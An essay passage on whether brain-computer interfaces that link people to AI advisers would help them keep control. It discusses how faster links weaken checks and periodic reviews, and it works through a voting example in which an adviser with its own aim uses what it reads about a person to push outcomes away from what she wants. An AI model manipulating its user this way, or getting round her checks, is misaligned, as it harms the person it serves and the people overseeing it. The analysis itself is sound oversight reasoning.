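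These implants also carry information mainly in one direction. They turn brain signals into commands, but the AI's answers still reach the person through his eyes and ears, so the implants give an AI no new way to supply his beliefs or options. Inc. Russia reports that Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound both to receive information from the brain and to send it. If that worked, it might give an AI a direct channel into the brain, but nobody has built one that could deliver advice.

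### What a closer connection would change

With a fast adviser, checking already causes most of the delay, and a faster connection would increase its share. If an implant cut the time to ask a question and read the answer from 20 seconds to 2, a 20-second check would go from half of the total time to about nine-tenths. Occasional reviews would also miss more. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who can see a particular entrance only once every three minutes, which is long enough for an intruder to get in. If a person reviewed her AI's advice once a month, much more of it would go unchecked between reviews if it advised her every few seconds.

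Some small pauses could disappear too. Neuralink's participants used to press a button to start and stop the decoding of their speech, but the new software detects when they are trying to speak. That helps people who are losing control of their muscles. But pressing a button or typing a sentence also gives a healthy user a chance to reconsider.

A closer connection would affect privacy in two ways. Other people would see less of the AI's advice to a voter, since her husband could read a letter but not a signal sent to her brain. But the AI might learn more about her, which could leave her much worse off. Suppose the superintendent knows only that the voter's ideal is somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. If he has one chance to propose a budget and cares only about how close the result is to 90, his best proposal is 60, which she is certain to accept. If he could read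 from her brain that her ideal is 50, he would propose 80, and the result would be 20 points further from her ideal.

Outside checks would also become harder. A person can write down her own answer before she asks an AI only if she can tell which ideas came first. If a device sent suggestions into her brain, she might not be able to tell. Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment suggested that people already sometimes feel they caused things they didn't. Changing advisers could be harder too. Neuralink's prototype and OpenAI's investment both link an interface to a particular company's AI. If an implant's maker decided which AIs could use it, she might need another operation to switch.

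A closer connection would not change whose aim determines the outcome. If an AI wants 90 and the voter wants 50, exchanging information faster doesn't bring those numbers closer. Altman's alternatives leave out the possibility that a person could merge with an AI and still have it choose her direction. Merging would keep people in control only if the AI's aims already followed theirs, or if people could make them do so.

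The best argument for a closer connection is that it would help an AI that was trying to serve its user. OpenAI says that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent". The hand surgeon could have learned through such a connection that his patient played the violin. But an adviser with its own aim could use what it learned about a person to work out how much she would accept.
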